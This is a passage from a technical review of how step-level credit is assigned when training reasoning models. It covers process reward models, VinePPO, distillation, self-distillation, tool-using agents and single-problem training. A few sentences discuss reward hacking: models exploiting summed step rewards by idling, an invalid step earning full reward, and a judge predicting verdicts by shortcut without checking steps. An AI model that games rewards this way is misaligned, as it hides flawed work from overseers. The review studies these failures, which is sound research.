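A system that maximises the sum of the values takes route C and loses a third of the possible reward. The sum counts route C's value of 1/2 at the first step again as part of the 2/3 at the second. The advantage avoids this double counting because, at the second step, it subtracts the value already credited to the first. Adding up soft labels also double counts, so it rewards a model for every idle step it takes from a promising position, which is one way models can exploit learned step rewards.

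The guarantee weakens when the advantages are estimates. If their mean squared error is *ε*, the loss in true reward can reach 2*H*√(*Cε*), plus any loss from imperfect training. Here *H* is the number of steps, and *C* measures how well the data cover the steps that any policy might take. With fifty steps and *C* = 4, keeping this bound below 0.1 requires a typical error of no more than 0.0005 per step. Actual losses may be far smaller than this worst case, but eight continuations per step are far too few to reach that accuracy by themselves.

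The theorem's guarantee also applies only to the final reward, not to whether each step is valid. Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 is invalid but gives the correct answer, 1/4. The step therefore raises the chance of a right answer to 100 per cent and receives the same reward as a valid solution.

### Learning step grades from verdicts alone

A verdict on the final answer is much easier to obtain than human grades or continuations, and researchers have tried to use it to judge whether steps are correct. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) train a model to estimate the probability *p*_t that each opening part of a solution contains an error. They connect these probabilities to the verdict by the rule that a solution is wrong if and only if at least one step is wrong. By contrast, methods that add or average step scores spread the blame evenly across steps, and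 methods that use continuations make a step's score depend on what comes after it.

The obvious way to apply the rule, taking the largest *p*_t as the predicted chance that the whole solution is wrong, failed in preliminary tests. The model turned into an outcome reward model. Because the complete solution contains every earlier step, the model could predict the verdict from the last *p*_t alone, and it gave all the other steps the same meaningless score.

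The remedy is a weighted average that favours high probabilities without ignoring the rest:

*p̂* = Σ *w*_t *p*_t,  where *w*_t = *e*^(*p*_t/*α*) / Σ_j *e*^(*p*_j/*α*).

If the probabilities after three steps are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, and *α* is 0.2, the result is 0.87, compared with a maximum of 0.9 and a plain average of 0.4. A smaller *α* brings the result closer to the maximum. Because every part of the solution keeps some weight, training also encourages sensible scores for the early steps. In the paper's tests, this method found errors and selected answers better than earlier methods trained on verdicts.

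*The Weakest Link Tells It All* also proves that only the true labels minimise the average training loss when *α* is small enough. The proof assumes a limit on how much more often a correct opening occurs in failed solutions than in successful ones. In the fifty-step example without repairs, a correct first step leads to failure about 174 times as often as to success. The limit must then be large and *α* correspondingly small, which again puts nearly all the weight on one step. The rule also fails when a flawed solution reaches the right answer. Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, and marking that solution right would teach the model that the crossing-out is valid.

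### A judge that reasons before it grades

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* takes a different approach, called TIPS. A language model reads a solution, writes an assessment, labels every step, and then predicts whether the final answer is right. Its reward is 1 if that prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. GRPO applies the reward to everything the model wrote, so the step labels improve only to the extent that checking steps carefully makes the prediction more accurate.

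The paper gives a lower bound on how much the written assessment *Z* must reveal about the true step labels *Y*:

*I*(*Z*; *Y* | *R*) ≥ *H*(*D* | *R*) − *H*(*P*_e) − *H*(*D* | *Y*, *R*).

*D* is the true verdict, *R* is what the judge's network represents before it writes anything, and *P*_e is the judge's error rate. The three terms on the right quantify the paper's three conditions, described earlier. If both verdicts look equally likely at first sight, the judge errs 5 per cent of the time, and the step labels predict the verdict as well as the judge does, the bound is 1 − 0.29 − 0.29 = 0.43 bits.

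The bound, like the information in a verdict, can never exceed one bit, but locating the first error in the ten-step example takes about three bits. The theorem therefore guarantees that the assessment contains some information about the steps, but not that it contains enough to locate the error.

In experiments, the judge did much better than the bound requires. Training on 3,200 solutions with verdicts raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2. Two doctoral-level annotators checked a sample of 60 solutions graded by a related, weaker version of the judge. That version had correctly located the first error in 47 of them, and its explanation was also accurate in 38 of those 47.

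The conditions behind the bound sometimes fail in practice. A judge that can guess the verdict by a shortcut does not need to check the steps. An older Qwen model quickly learned to predict verdicts, while its ability to locate errors peaked early and then declined. The link between steps and outcomes is also looser for agents that use tools. They may fail because they never took a necessary action, in which case no single step in the record is clearly wrong. On a set of such tasks, the accuracy of locating the first error rose by only 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points, to between 45 and 49 per cent.

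The written assessment is essential too. When the judge had to output labels without reasoning first, training improved its score by 0.7 points instead of 13.9, and its verdicts got worse.

### The current state of step grading

The table shows recent ProcessBench scores as the TIPS paper reports them. *SCAN* (2025) is a method for reducing mistakes in labels from continuations, and ImplicitPRM learns step scores from verdicts without written reasoning.

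| Grader | Labels used in training it to grade | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | none | 87.9 |
| TIPS, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 3,200 verdicts | 85.2 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct | none | 79.4 |
| Claude-4.7-Opus | none | 79.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | continuations and a judge model | 78.3 |
| TIPS, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 3,200 verdicts | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | none | 63.8 |
| *SCAN*, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | continuations | 61.7 |
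| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | human step labels | 56.5 |
| ImplicitPRM, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 197,000 verdicts | 41.5 |

Most of these graders start from different models, so the table can't be used to rank the kinds of label. It does show that general models never trained on step labels now grade steps better than the specialised model trained on human labels, which started from a much older model. The four rows for Qwen3-4B-Instruct are more informative because they share a starting model. There, 3,200 verdicts and a written assessment produced a far better grader than 197,000 verdicts without one. Better mathematical ability does not explain the gain, because training the same model to solve problems left its ProcessBench score at 62.8.

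Getting better at finding errors still does little to help a model pick right answers. In the TIPS paper's version of the test with eight answers, the thinking model picked a right answer 72.8 per cent of the time before training and 73.3 per cent after, although training raised its ProcessBench score by 25 points. A perfect picker would have reached 78.1 per cent, so there was room for a larger gain. A buyer of step labels therefore needs to know what they will be used for. Labels for correctness are most clearly useful for finding where reasoning went wrong.

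### What each kind of label costs

| Label | Work for one ten-step solution | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Human grades | a trained person reads every step up to the first error | correctness, with a separate mark for progress |
| Continuations | up to 80 continuations, or about 27 with binary search | usefulness to the model that continues |
| Judge model | the judge reads the solution once | correctness, as far as the judge can tell |
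| Verdict on the answer | one automatic check | the outcome only |

At eight continuations per step, labelling 860,000 ten-step solutions would take up to 69 million continuations. *SCAN* identifies the amount of computation and the high rate of mistakes as the two main obstacles to this method. Running a judge model needs less computation, but requires a model already trained to recognise the errors.

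Judging whether a solution is correct takes almost no work only where a program can check the answer. Lightman and colleagues point out that, without such a check, judging a solution takes about as much work as finding its first mistake. In subjects that lack one, labeling each step up to the first error would take people little more work than labeling the whole solution correct or incorrect.

### Process and outcome reward models for tool use

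Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, where a wrong step is usually easy to define. *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison for systems that call tools such as a search engine, a calculator or a weather service. Its 485 questions each require a chain of tool calls, and people verified the answers and step labels. A step counts as correct if it is a reasonable action towards the final answer, a standard that combines elements of correctness and usefulness.

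Nath and colleagues used synthetic training data, in which Llama-3.1-8B wrote the attempts and GPT-4o judged each step and rewrote the bad ones. They trained process and outcome reward models on 10, 25, 50 and 100 per cent of this data, then had each model pick the best of 30 attempts per question. The process model did better at every size. With all the data, it picked a correct attempt 42.65 per cent of the time when the original Llama model wrote the attempts, compared with 23.89 per cent for the outcome model. When a version of Llama trained on good examples wrote them, the process model reached 60.25 per cent and led by about 11 percentage points.

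That lead depends on how the step scores become one score for the attempt.

| Score of an attempt | Right picks |
|---|---|
| Highest step score | 60.25% |
| Average step score | 25.74% |
| Lowest step score | 23.68% |
| Product of step scores | 23.06% |

Only the highest step score beats the outcome model here, and the other three fall more than 20 points behind it. Nath and colleagues explain that the average and the minimum penalise every wrong step, even if the system later recovers, and that the product favours short attempts. The highest score tends to come from a step near the end, when the attempt already looks likely to succeed. Using the highest score therefore largely measures whether the attempt is about to succeed, and ignores mistakes along the way.

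The comparison also somewhat favours the process model, because Nath and colleagues tried four ways of combining scores and four kinds of step label, then compared the best benchmark result with that of a single outcome model. When only the kind of label changed, the result varied from 45.70 to 60.25 per cent. The best version graded each whole tool call together with the result it returned. Without the returned results, the figure fell to 55.43 per cent, since a search query can look sensible even when the page it finds is useless.

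## Working out step credit during training

Training can estimate each step's contribution without human step labels by restarting attempts partway through, having a stronger teacher model score every token, or showing the model the solution and having it score its own work. Each approach replaces GRPO's uniform credit, and each has beaten GRPO on some measure of data or computing. The evidence is strongest where restarting from any point takes little compute or where a suitable teacher exists. Later tests contradict several of the gains from self-scoring, and agents that act through tools often can't return to an earlier point.

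### Why learned critics do poorly on long reasoning

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual method before GRPO, trains a critic alongside the policy. After each attempt, training moves the critic's prediction at every point closer to the reward the attempt received. PPO then uses these predictions in place of the true values to calculate each step's advantage.

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) measured how accurate these predictions are while a model with 7 billion weights learns to solve MATH problems. They estimated the true value of each point in a solution by having the model continue from it 256 times. The critic often gave high values to hopeless positions and low values to promising ones. For most of training, it picked the best of five possible next steps from the same point only slightly more often than chance. Its errors also grew towards the end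 of a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the critic can rely on memory for openings, which resemble one another, but that later text varies too much for this.

This critic explained 70 to 90 per cent of the variation in rewards, a good score on the standard measure of a critic's quality. A critic could reach that score mostly by telling easy problems from hard ones, which does not help it compare two steps of the same solution. Such weak step credit may explain why GRPO lost so little by dropping the critic.

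### Sampled continuations

VinePPO, the method that Kazemnejad and colleagues propose, measures the value of each point instead of predicting it. It averages the rewards of *K* sampled continuations, much as some builders of step reward models do to make their labels:

*V̂*(*s*) = (*R*₁ + … + *R*_K) / *K*

*Â*(*s*, *a*) = *V̂*(after the step) − *V̂*(before the step).

Restarting a solution partway through is easy with text, because it only requires feeding the question and the first part of the solution back into the model. VinePPO samples new continuations from the current policy at every update, with *K* = 9 by default.

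Suppose an attempt has four steps and ends in a wrong answer. The table gives the results of nine continuations from each point. The last column gives the uniform credit, calculated with a baseline of 0.44 and without dividing by the standard deviation.

| Point in the attempt | Right answers out of nine | Estimated value | Credit for the latest step | Uniform credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 4 | 0.44 | | |
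| After step 1 | 4 | 0.44 | 0 | −0.44 |
| After step 2 | 7 | 0.78 | +0.33 | −0.44 |
| After step 3 | 1 | 0.11 | −0.67 | −0.44 |
| After step 4, wrong answer | none needed | 0 | −0.11 | −0.44 |

Step 2 was a good idea, but step 3 ruined it. Training on the estimated credit makes step 2 more likely even though the attempt failed, while uniform credit makes it less likely.

These estimates are noisy. The 0.33 estimate has a standard error of about 0.22, so this single attempt is weak evidence that step 2 helped. But the noise has no systematic direction, so it averages out over many attempts for any *K*. In tests with *K* at 1, 3 and 9, accuracy rose each time.

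This one attempt took 36 continuations. Each round of training took up to five times as long with VinePPO as with PPO for a 1.1-billion-weight model, and up to twice as long for a 7-billion-weight model. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy sooner on the same hardware. The smaller model needed nine times fewer updates and a third of the time, and the larger one needed 2.8 times fewer updates and about two-thirds of the time. Both methods made 64 attempts per question, not counting continuations, so VinePPO may have generated more tokens in total.

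### Restarting from the mistake

Kazemnejad and colleagues also found that most steps barely change the chance of success, which suggests that sampling nine continuations for every step is wasteful. Samanta and colleagues instead sample from only one point in a failed attempt. Their model writes its reasoning as a series of separate thoughts, and their method picks one, keeps everything before it, and samples four new endings. It compares the endings' rewards with one another, as GRPO does with whole attempts, and adjusts only the probabilities of the new text. Together with four ordinary attempts from the question, this makes eight samples in total.

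Random-Reset Policy Optimization (RRPO) picks the restart point at random. Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO) prompts the model to find the first wrong thought in its own failed attempt, then restarts just before that thought.

A theorem shows how much choosing restart points well could help. A point is improvable if some next step there has an advantage of at least *τ*, and *p* is the share of visited points that are improvable. A reliable update takes on the order of 1/(*τ*²*p*²) samples with random restarts, but only on the order of 1/*τ*² with a perfect guide to the improvable points. If one point in ten is improvable, the guide reduces the number of samples a hundredfold and raises the guaranteed improvement per update about fivefold. The theorem covers only one update, and no model can identify its own mistakes perfectly.

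Samanta and colleagues compared where a model chose to restart on programming tasks with where a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, judged the first error to be. About half of the restarts came at or before that error. At least one of the four new endings succeeded in 28.7 per cent of those cases, compared with 16.3 per cent of cases where the retained text already contained the error.

After training on 400 olympiad problems, SRPO had the best score on seven of ten tests with one model and on six of ten with another. RRPO did about as well as GRPO, which suggests that restarts help mainly when they are well placed. But on olympiad problems, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 26.0 per cent before training, 25.0 after GRPO and 25.5 after SRPO. The large gains came in subjects absent from training. In physics, SRPO scored 45.5 per cent and GRPO 26.9, with standard deviations of 11.8 and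 6.8 over three runs. Better credit for steps in mathematics does not obviously explain this pattern.

### A teacher's score on every token

On-policy distillation needs no restarts, because every token gets its own score, log *q* − log *π*, from the teacher's probability *q* and the student's probability *π*. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.05, the score is ln 0.1, or −2.3. Averaged over the student's own choices, the score is the negative of the reverse KL divergence,

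KL(*π* ‖ *q*) = E_π[log *π*(token) − log *q*(token)],

which measures how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's. It is zero only when the two agree.

Thinking Machines uses each token's score as its advantage in an ordinary policy-gradient update and ignores the token's effect on later tokens. The score doesn't depend on the final answer, so training can use unfinished attempts. The teacher only has to score the student's text, which takes much less time than generating it.

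Alibaba's Qwen3 Technical Report contains the best-known results, which Thinking Machines quotes. In all three rows, the student model had first learned to imitate a teacher's solutions. AIME'24 is a mathematics competition, and GPQA-Diamond is a test of graduate-level science.

| Training | AIME'24 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
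| Imitation, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation produced the better student in a tenth of the time, although someone had already paid to train the teacher.

To isolate the effect of denser feedback, Thinking Machines trained a model with reinforcement learning and then distilled the trained model into a fresh copy of the original. Reinforcement learning took 70 updates to reach its final score, and the copy matched that score in fewer than 10. Because distillation also worked with shorter attempts and smaller batches, it used 50 to 100 times less computation overall.

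Distillation can also reuse a problem many times, so it can work with far fewer distinct problems, though it still needs thousands of attempts. Thinking Machines repeated the experiment with one randomly chosen problem, the limit of √*x*(∛(*x* + 1) − ∛(*x* − 1)) as *x* approaches infinity. The student made 256 attempts at it in each of 20 consecutive updates, or 5,120 in all, and came close to the teacher's score on AIME'24. Under outcome supervision, repeating one problem often leads a model to memorise the answer. In distillation, the teacher instead scores every choice in an attempt, and many of those choices also arise in other problems.

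### The need for a suitable teacher

Distillation requires a teacher that already has the skill, so in the controlled comparison the run of 70 updates had to come first. Thinking Machines attributes the difference to reinforcement learning using most of its computation to search for good strategies, while distillation only copies the strategy that the search found. A laboratory training its strongest model has no better model to copy, but an earlier version of the same model can sometimes serve as the teacher. In one case, training on a company's documents had lowered a model's score for following instructions from 85 to 79 per cent, and distillation from the original model brought it back to 83.

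A higher-scoring model is not always a better teacher. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1.5-billion-weight student separately with two teachers. One was the student itself after further reinforcement learning, and the other was a slightly stronger 7-billion-weight model from the same family. The student closed more than 80 per cent of the gap to the first teacher but did not improve with the second.

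Li and colleagues then used the model that had received the extra reinforcement learning as the student. The 7-billion-weight teacher still scored slightly higher, but learning from it erased all the student's gains from reinforcement learning. They conclude that, for the student to improve, the teacher must reason in a similar style and must have learned something the student has not. A student may learn little that is new from a larger model trained on the same data.

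The unsuccessful teacher's scores did reflect correctness. When one attempt was right and the other wrong, the right one got the higher average score about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the successful teacher. Li and colleagues suggest that the unsuccessful teacher's token scores had conflicting effects that cancelled out in the update, but they did not test this. Whatever the reason, a teacher's scores can identify the better attempt without helping the student improve.

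Long attempts cause a separate problem, because the teacher has to judge text it would never have written. When the teacher took over after the student's first 1,000 tokens, its accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's. After 16,000 tokens, it was only 2 points higher. Training worked best with attempts of 3,000 to 7,000 tokens, and with 10,000 or more it tended to break down late in the run. In the 15,000-token runs, the breakdown started at the end of the attempts and spread towards the beginning.

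Even reliable scores can distort an update. Ko, Abdali and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Efficiently via Relaxed On-Policy Distillation*, found that most tokens receive almost no credit, while a few receive large penalties that dominate the update and can suppress plausible lines of reasoning too early. Their method controls where the scores apply, how strongly, and when during training. They report up to 12 times better sample efficiency than other recent methods.

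### The model as its own teacher

Self-distillation removes the need for a stronger model by giving the teacher more information instead. SDPO, the method in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, gives each token credit by comparing the model's probabilities with and without the feedback on its attempt:

log *π*(token | question, feedback, text so far) − log *π*(token | question, text so far).

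In one example, the model had to write a function that returns all numbers from 1 to *n*, and the feedback was that the list should leave out *n*. The model then gave most tokens scores near zero and marked down the place where its code went wrong. If the only feedback is whether an attempt succeeded, SDPO shows the model a successful attempt from the same group. SDPO takes only slightly more compute than GRPO, since the model rereads its attempts without writing new ones.

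SDPO solved 48.8 per cent of a set of competitive programming problems, compared with 41.2 per cent for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter of the attempts. On science questions and tool use, SDPO scored 70.2 per cent, compared with 66.6 per cent for GRPO.

*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows the teacher a written solution to the problem instead of feedback on the attempt. The method, on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), makes one attempt per problem and stops it after 1,024 tokens, whereas GRPO made eight attempts of up to 16,384 tokens each. OPSD reached similar accuracy with 8 to 12 times fewer generated tokens. Both methods improved accuracy modestly. Over four mathematics tests, a model with 8 billion weights scored 50.0 per cent before training, 51.3 after GRPO and 52.2 after OPSD. With 1.7 billion weights, OPSD did slightly worse than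 GRPO, perhaps because a model that small can't make good use of the solution.

### How self-distillation fails

The programming result for SDPO came from problems the model had also trained on, with only some of the test cases held back. In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment but kept half of the problems out of training. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after 200 updates.

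| Model | SDPO, training problems with new test cases | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

SDPO learned the training problems without becoming better at programming. It also wrote fewer distinct solutions than GRPO. It led early on the training problems, but with both Qwen models GRPO overtook it after about 160 updates. SRPO's reported gains in programming warrant similar caution, because Samanta and colleagues also tested it on its training problems with new test cases.

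Performance in other subjects also fell. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on chemistry questions with SDPO raised its chemistry score to 77.7 per cent, compared with 68.9 per cent for GRPO. But the model's average score across biology, materials science, physics and tool use fell by 16.6 points with SDPO, while it rose by 1.6 points with GRPO.

The gains from OPSD may have little to do with the solution shown to the teacher. Zhao and colleagues disclosed that their teacher's prompt accidentally used the format for Qwen's "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at length, while the student's did not. Adhinarta and colleagues found that a teacher with the solution and one without it gave very similar probabilities. Copying the thinking mode affected accuracy much more than the solution did.

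They also tested the theory behind self-distillation. An ideal teacher would give each attempt *y* the probability

*π**(*y*) ∝ *π*(*y*) × *e*^(*R*(*y*)/*β*),

which raises the probability of every successful attempt by the same factor. For a right-or-wrong reward, the first small update towards this teacher has exactly the same direction as the policy gradient. Adhinarta and colleagues compared actual updates with the policy gradient on unseen problems. Updates from SDPO and OPSD matched it less well than GRPO's updates from the same training problems, and often pointed away from it. A model that has read the solution is evidently a poor substitute for the ideal teacher.

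Part of the problem is that the student has to match the teacher's predictions, which depend on a written solution the student can't see. Suppose a problem has two equally good methods and the written solution uses one of them. The teacher favours that method from the first line, but the student can't tell from the question which one to choose. It can memorise the choice for each training problem or learn an unhelpful average. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) reports that models trained this way began to mention a "reference solution" they had not been given. They did so more often as training continued, and their accuracy on new problems peaked within 10 to 20 updates and then declined.

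A teacher that is given the answer also has no need to express uncertainty. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) found drops of up to 40 per cent in mathematical accuracy and traced them to students that had stopped expressing uncertainty as they reasoned. This made the students' solutions shorter and worked for the kinds of problem in the training set, but on unfamiliar problems a model benefits from questioning its approach and changing it.

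Agents that take many turns can fail completely when trained by self-distillation alone. In *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026), the entropy of one model's choices, a measure of their randomness, rose from 0.009 to 1.27 within 12 updates of this training, and the model's reward later fell to zero. Under GRPO, the entropy never exceeded 0.009.

One remedy keeps the verdict in charge of whether a token becomes more or less likely. *CEPO* (2026) reports that OPSD and SDPO fell below the untrained model on four of five tests, and describes a method called RLSD that multiplies each token's GRPO advantage *A* by

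(1 − *λ*) + *λ* × clip(*w*).

Here *w* is *q*/*π* in a correct attempt and *π*/*q* in a wrong one, *λ* sets how much the teacher affects the credit, and "clip" keeps *w* close to 1. Tokens that the informed teacher favours get more credit when the attempt succeeds and less blame when it fails, but the teacher can't turn credit into blame or blame into credit.

Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, review the research on self-distillation and find that its main failure is narrowing the range of reasoning paths. They suggest adjusting which tokens the teacher scores, what input it receives, and how its influence changes during training. Self-distillation can speed up learning on the training problems, but the evidence so far that it improves reasoning more widely is weak.

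### Defining credit for agents that use tools

An agent that browses websites or edits software changes things outside its own text, which makes it harder even to define what a step contributed. Zhang defines the credit of a step *a* by comparison with a reference step *a*′:

credit = E[*R* | same state, take *a*] − E[*R* | same state, take *a*′].

A step's credit is measured against a reference step drawn from a stated distribution, and both branches must then continue under the same rules. If the reference steps come from the policy itself and the policy continues afterwards, the credit is the advantage. The credit can change with the reference. For example, a web search might be worth 0.3 compared with answering immediately and nothing compared with a slightly different search.

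If engineers can restore the exact state before a step, they can run both branches and compare the rewards. Zhang proves that the average difference is then an unbiased estimate of the step's credit. Restoring the state may be possible in a programming environment, because a computer can save and reload its files. But a live website may have changed in the meantime, and a message sent to a customer can't be taken back. Even for pure text, feeding the same words back into a model may not restore its exact internal state, so Zhang recommends repeating supposedly identical branches to measure how much they differ.

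### Why a text log may not reveal whether a step helped

Without restored states, researchers have to work from logs of past runs. Zhang proves that a log of the text, steps and results may not be enough to tell even whether a step helped or hurt. Suppose a server has a hidden setting that is on in half of all runs. The agent happens to call tool 1 whenever the setting is on and tool 0 whenever it is off. The text before the call is always the same, and every run succeeds. The log doesn't record what would have happened with the other tool, so it fits both of the last two columns.

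| Hidden setting | Tool called | Logged result | Other tool, case A | Other tool, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 1 | success | tool 0 fails | tool 0 succeeds |
| Off | 0 | success | tool 1 succeeds | tool 1 fails |

In case A, tool 1 would always succeed and tool 0 would succeed half the time, so calling tool 1 raises the chance of success by one half. In case B, calling tool 1 lowers the chance by one half. Both cases produce the same log, so no amount of logged data can distinguish them.

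The result depends on a hidden factor that affects both the agent's choice and the outcome. If the log contains the model's entire input and the model chooses partly at random, its choices in identical situations work like a randomised experiment. Comparing success rates would then reveal the average effect. Zhang's general requirements are that, given the log, the choice must be unrelated to how well each option would have turned out, and each option must have some chance of being taken. Even when these hold, two long runs seldom reach identical situations, so there may be very few comparisons to make.

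### Credit for whole turns

Most methods for agents assign credit to a turn, meaning one complete response and the tool call it makes. They differ mainly in how they estimate that credit without restoring the environment to an earlier state. GiGPO finds states that different attempts reached, such as the same web page, and compares what happened after each choice. It needs no critic or extra attempts, but it needs a reliable way to recognise matching states.

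AgentPRM returns to a learned critic, because repeating tool calls for every continuation costs too much. It updates the value of each turn using the critic's own prediction for the next one:

*V*(*s*_t) ← *V*(*s*_t) + *α*[*r*_t + *γV*(*s*_{t+1}) − *V*(*s*_t)],

where *r*_t is any immediate reward, *α* sets the size of the change, and *γ* sets the weight of later rewards. If the critic predicts 0.4 now and 0.6 after the next turn, with no immediate reward, *α* = 0.1 and *γ* = 1, the first prediction rises to 0.42. Information about the outcome thus moves backwards a turn at a time without any repeated runs, but an error in one prediction also spreads to earlier ones. According to Zhang, AgentPRM reported eight times better sample efficiency than training on sampled continuations.

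During training, SWEET-RL gives its critic the correct answer and the rest of the attempt, while the agent gets only the information it would have in use. HCAPO uses a language model to review the finished attempt and predict how other choices would have turned out. Zhang warns that such a judgement depends on the model that makes it, and that knowing the result does not show whether a decision was good or just lucky.

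Training may also be able to skip most turns. CARL updates the policy only at turns where the agent was uncertain, and matched the results of full training with 72 per cent fewer gradient updates. Uncertainty is only a rough guide to importance, since an agent can be confident about a disastrous choice.

These results come from different tasks, models and budgets, and Zhang declines to rank the methods. Most of the methods also credit a turn according to its outcome, regardless of what the agent could have known at the time. A search that finds nothing may make the agent less likely to search again, even if searching was the most sensible choice.

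## How many problems and attempts answer-only training uses

Models that learn only from final answers typically make millions of attempts on a much smaller number of problems. In an extreme case, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) doubled a small model's score on a mathematics test by having it attempt a single algebra problem almost two million times (*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*). Rewarding only the layout of the answer also produced most of that gain, so the experiment is better evidence about the starting model than about how little data a model needs to learn mathematics.

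### Published training volumes

R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent over a training run of 5.3 million attempts. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the run at 100,000 GPU hours, or 3.75 per cent of the computation used for pretraining.

The number of distinct questions is less certain. *DeepSeek-R1* reports 1.6 passes through the questions, which implies the 208,000 given earlier, but its list of training data has only about 80,000 reasoning questions: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. With 80,000 questions, the run would have gone through the set about four times and made 67 attempts at each question instead of 26. The list may describe the data for the later R1 model rather than R1-Zero, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

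Khatri and colleagues trained on about 52,000 mathematics problems from a public set. Their standard update used 48 problems with 16 attempts at each, so one pass through the set took about 1,080 updates. The longest run of their 8-billion-weight model lasted 7,400 updates, so it repeated most problems several times. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used far fewer problems and far more attempts at each. Their main sets had 5,000 and 6,000 problems, and a single update could use up to 65,536 attempts. Eighty-one updates of that size would use as many attempts as R1-Zero's whole run.

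| Source | Distinct problems | Attempts per batch | Batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* (R1-Zero) | about 80,000 or 208,000 | 512 | 10,400 |
| Khatri and colleagues, longest 8-billion-weight run | about 52,000 | 768 in the standard setup | 7,400 |
| Cheng and colleagues, easier problems | 6,000 | up to 65,536 | varied |
| Wang and colleagues, one problem | 1 | 1,024 | 1,860 |

### Training on one problem

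Wang and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model. To choose a problem, they trained the model on 1,209 problems and ranked them by how much its accuracy on each varied during training. The top-ranked problem was to find the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail. The untrained model usually set up the equation correctly and had trouble only with the last step, the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.70. The answer key has 12.8, which the model gave in 6 per cent of its attempts.

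Each batch contained 128 copies of the problem, with eight attempts at each copy. After 1,860 batches, or 1.9 million attempts, the model's score on MATH500, a test of 500 competition problems, had risen from 36.0 to 74.0 per cent. Training on all 1,209 problems gave a best score of 75.2 per cent after 1.2 million attempts. Using a single problem therefore reduced the number of problems needed but not the number of attempts, and Wang and colleagues say their method saves no computation and may need more. Both scores are somewhat inflated because each is the best its run reached on the test itself.

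The model solved the sail problem almost every time after fewer than 100 batches, yet its test scores kept rising, even though GRPO gets no learning signal from a group in which every attempt succeeds. Wang and colleagues attribute the continued improvement to a part of the training objective that rewards varied output. It causes an occasional mistake, and when only one attempt in a group fails, that attempt receives a large negative advantage. After about 1,400 batches, the model began to surround its calculation for the sail problem with multilingual gibberish, but its answers to test problems stayed readable and accurate.

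The choice of problem mattered less than one would expect from the ranking. Most of the other problems Wang and colleagues tried, including some near the bottom of the ranking, raised the score by about 30 points or more.

### What the single problem taught

Several controls help to separate mathematical skill from other improvements. The table gives the best MATH500 score in each version of the sail experiment.

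| Training | MATH500 |
|---|---|
| Standard method, recorded answer 12.8 | 74.8% |
| More accurate answer, 12.7 | 73.4% |
| Wrong answer that the model sometimes gives, 4 | 57.0% |
| Wrong answer that the model never gives | 64.4% |
| Reward for varied output only | 63.4% |
| No reward for correctness or for varied output | 39.0% |

If the answer used for training is wrong and the model never gives it, the model earns no rewards for correctness, and training rewards only varied output. This still raised the score by more than 27 points, although it gave the model no information about which answers were right. About 40 per cent of the untrained model's answers ended in repetition, and rewarding varied output may have raised the score by breaking these loops.

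Wang and colleagues also tested a reward given only for putting the final answer in a box, whether or not it was correct. With the sail problem, this format reward raised the MATH500 score to 65.4 per cent, compared with 72.8 per cent when they rewarded correct answers in the same set of tests. Format therefore accounts for up to four-fifths of the gain on MATH500, and about two-thirds of the average gain over six tests. The format reward also recovered about three-quarters of the MATH500 gain from the full set of 1,209 problems.

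The untrained model still scored 35.8 per cent when a language model graded its answers and ignored the box, so its failures were not simply correct answers written outside the box. Learning the format seems to have included learning to finish a solution, which is useful but requires very little information about mathematics.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a larger model in the same family, improved from 51.0 to 75.4 per cent on MATH500 when the prompt included the sail problem and one of the model's own solutions to it. Training on the problem raised the score to 79.2. The model must already have had most of the required ability, since an example in a prompt doesn't change a model's weights.

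Results from other models also suggest that much of the effect comes from the starting model. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score rose only from 40.8 to 45.8 per cent with the one problem, and to 43.2 with all 1,209. More problems helped a model that had already learned to write long solutions by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Its score on the AMC 2023 competition rose from 60.9 to 71.6 per cent with one problem and to 80.6 with the full set. A model that can already finish its answers may still have much more to learn after training on a single problem.

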